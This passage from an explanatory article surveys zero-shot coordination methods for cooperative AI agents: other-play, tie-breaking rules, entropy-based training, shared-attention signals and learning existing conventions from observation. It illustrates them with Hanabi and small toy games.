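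Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, also each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The game with the other-play agent had the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks, and the scores were tied on two.

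Other-play can remove only the conventions that depend on the symmetries it is given. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours doesn't change this convention, so other-play doesn't remove it, but a partner trained separately has no way to know it. Cross-play scores also fell as the networks grew larger and found more varied strategies.

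### When the solutions to other-play tie

Other-play can have several best policies that are incompatible with one another. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two agents and two levers. In each of two rounds, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

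Neither lever stands out, so both agents choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they choose at random again. "Repeat" and "switch" each earn 0.5 in total on average when both agents follow the same policy. If one agent learned to repeat and the other to switch, they fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first, and earn −0.5 on average. If training runs are equally likely to find either policy, cross-play averages 0.

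Relabelling the levers cannot turn "repeat" into "switch", so the tie between them does not come from a symmetry, and other-play does not break it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues proved that other-play is the best algorithm for separately trained partners to share, but their proof assumes that other-play has a single best policy.

Treutlein and colleagues add a rule for choosing among the best policies. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores come from a neural network whose random weights all designers generate from the same seed. The network's inputs are descriptions of play that replace the original labels with numbers in order of first appearance, so the first lever pulled becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on.

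Two designers agree as long as both have trained the policy that the score favours at least once. If each run is equally likely to find "repeat" or "switch", a designer who trains four policies has a 1 in 16 chance of missing the favoured one, and two such designers disagree about 12% of the time. With 32 policies each, they almost never disagree. In the experiments, cross-play came close to the best possible score.

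Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal when designers share an algorithm but no labels, yet they reject it as an answer to the original problem. Designers who can share a random seed have agreed on an arbitrary convention, and the original problem assumes that strangers have no such agreement. Treutlein and colleagues propose instead that designers share only general ideas, such as "repeat what worked", and no seeds or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

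In another of their games, the agents have different tasks, so they can tell each other apart. Other-play then has one agent switch levers after a mismatch while the other stays. This guarantees a match between agents trained together, but which agent switches is arbitrary, so separately trained partners may both switch and fail again. Treutlein and colleagues prefer that both agents choose at random after a mismatch, even though that policy has a lower other-play score.

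An agent that moves first can sometimes avoid leaving its partner with a tie to break. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this, which lets one agent depart from the usual convention when the other can work out the right reply. Suppose three plans look equally good: x answered by y, x answered by z, and w answered by z. After x, the partner cannot tell whether to reply with y or z, but after w, the only good reply is z. The first agent assumes that its partner chooses at random among replies that look equally good. If a wrong reply earns nothing, x is worth half as much as w, so the first agent plays w.

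### Training with high entropy

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which a designer may not have. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that a common training setting can do much the same work without one. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

In a game with one round, the agents then maximise $J(\pi)+\alpha H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy of their joint choice and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With a small $\alpha$, the objective in the X–Y–Z game has separate peaks near "both X" and "both Y", and a run's starting point determines which one it reaches. With a large enough $\alpha$, only one peak remains. Exchanging X and Y turns the best policy into an equally good one, which must be the same policy because there is only one best policy. Every run therefore ends at the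 same symmetry-equivariant policy.

In this game, the change happens at an $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, each agent plays Z about 44% of the time and X and Y about 28% each. The team earns only 0.69 because the bonus keeps the agents partly random. After training, each agent plays greedily, always taking its most likely action, Z, so the team earns 1.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative task has such a threshold if the agents store a separate preference for each action after each possible history. They later corrected the theorem. The proof assumes infinitely small learning steps and exact gradients, and they only conjecture that the result also holds for the noisy, finite steps of real training.

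In longer tasks, agents that also get credit for the entropy of their later choices may break a symmetry just to reach a state with many harmless options. The theorem covers an entropy bonus that leaves out later choices, like the one in PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

For Hanabi, the researchers used ordinary PPO, with each agent learning from its own observations. They compared an entropy coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

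| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The best earlier cross-play score for two players was 24.30, from an algorithm designed for the purpose. Setting the coefficient is not enough, however, because cross-play also depends on a setting that controls how far agents rely on their own value estimates instead of the rewards they observe. When the researchers changed this setting from 0.9 to 0.8, self-play in two-player Hanabi stayed at about 24.5 but cross-play fell to about 16. Errors in the value estimates can favour one of the tied options, and these errors differ from run to run.

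High-entropy training finds actions that work with a nearly random partner, such as Z, which earns 1 against anything. The best action to play with a stranger is not always of this kind. In another of Forkel and colleagues' games, two agents earn 3 if both play the first action, 3 if both play the second, 2 if both play the third and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the first two actions earn 1 each on average and the third earns ⅔. Greedy play therefore picks one of the first two, and separately trained agents average 1.5, although they would earn 2 if both played the third. Other-play finds the third action because it scores the first two at only 1.5.

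The method fails in the lever game in the same way. With a partner who chooses at random, a lever with a reward of 1 has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0.09 for the special lever, so agents trained above the threshold would ignore the only lever on which separately trained agents can agree.

In some tasks, no entropy coefficient works. Suppose Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the team 10 for guessing which it is and −10 for guessing wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or stop the game for a reward of 1. The light earns 10 in self-play, but agents from two runs may use opposite codes and earn −10 together. If the penalty is 3, showing the animal earns 7, and high-entropy training finds this policy. If the penalty is 8, showing the animal earns 2, which is still better than stopping. But if Bob always guesses, showing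 the animal beats stopping only when he is right more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a penalty of 3. High-entropy training keeps Bob too random to be that reliable, so Alice learns to stop. With less entropy, the agents go back to using the light.

The same thing may have happened in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that the agents no longer learned to play well.

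### Agreeing during play through shared attention

Avoiding arbitrary choices doesn't help if every option is equally good and the agents must still pick the same one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) isolates this case in a game with five cards. Two agents have seven steps to consider the cards, then each privately picks one. They score 1 if their picks match. Agents that guess at random match 20% of the time.

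The MATE method gives each agent a map of where its partner's network was focusing one step earlier, similar to how people follow a friend's gaze. The agents train with other-play, so they cannot rely on colours or positions, and the system translates each map into the receiver's labels. An extra training objective rewards each agent for focusing on the objects its partner is about to focus on.

MATE succeeded in 82.3% of games in cross-play and 87.2% in self-play. Other-play and high-entropy training stayed at chance in cross-play. Without other-play, MATE agents went back to private conventions, scoring perfectly in self-play but at chance in cross-play. Agents without the partner's map or the extra objective also stayed at chance.

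The comparison is uneven, because only MATE agents can observe anything about their partner during the game, and without that information agents trained separately cannot do better than guess. A simple rule would also use the maps better than the MATE agents do. Each agent first focuses on a random card. After a mismatch, each tosses a coin between its own last card and its partner's, and after a match both stay. This rule fails with probability $0.8\times(\tfrac12)^7$, or about 0.6%. The result shows that agents can learn to use such a signal, though they perform much worse than it allows.

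In a foraging game where two agents must reach the same apple together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In a cooking game where only one agent knows the recipe, it scored 132 against 125 for high-entropy training, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the second score. All the partners used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds. A partner from another developer would have to share its attention in a format that MATE can read, so the developers would have to agree on one in advance.

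### Observing the partners' convention first

If the partners already follow a convention, a newcomer that sees a little of their behaviour can learn the same one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, train the newcomer in simulation against copies of the other agents, and add a term that rewards each simulated agent for matching what the real ones did:

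$$J(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of observed states and actions of agent $i$, and $\lambda$ weights the observations against the return. The return drives the agents toward some convention that works, and the observations favor one convention over the others. A newcomer therefore needs far less data than it would to copy a whole policy. In the X–Y–Z game, seeing a partner play X once would be enough if the newcomer knew that the partner always played the same action.

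In a traffic game, ten agents drove to goals on a grid and lost 5 points for each collision. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer training by self-play to learn which side the existing group used. Imitating the same observations without self-play did not produce a good driver.

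In a language game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. The speaker can assign a different symbol to each landmark in $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways. A new speaker can learn the existing language by imitation alone, since it needs to learn only one symbol for each landmark. A new listener must also learn to move, and imitation alone failed badly for listeners even with hundreds of observations. Combining a fairly small number of observations with self-play worked for both roles.

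Observations can also lead agents to a better convention than they would find on their own. In a hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 or together catch a stag worth 5 to each of them. Agents trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt together. The researchers created hunters by changing the rewards during training. Newcomers trained under the original rewards with a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt with them, and they earned more than pairs trained together without observations.

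Lerer and Peysakhovich also consider two-agent games in which moving closer to a convention gives the partner more reason to follow it. They prove that if learning starts from the observed actions, every starting point that would otherwise lead to the observed convention still does, and that some observations make additional starting points lead to it.

The method assumes that the partners follow a stable convention and that their observed behaviour is typical of it. The extra term can also create a false convention if it stays strong throughout training. Suppose five simulated agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the observations force one agent to play A, the other four may still settle on B, even though the first agent would earn more by switching to B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training,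 though a constant $\lambda$ did not cause this problem in their own experiments.
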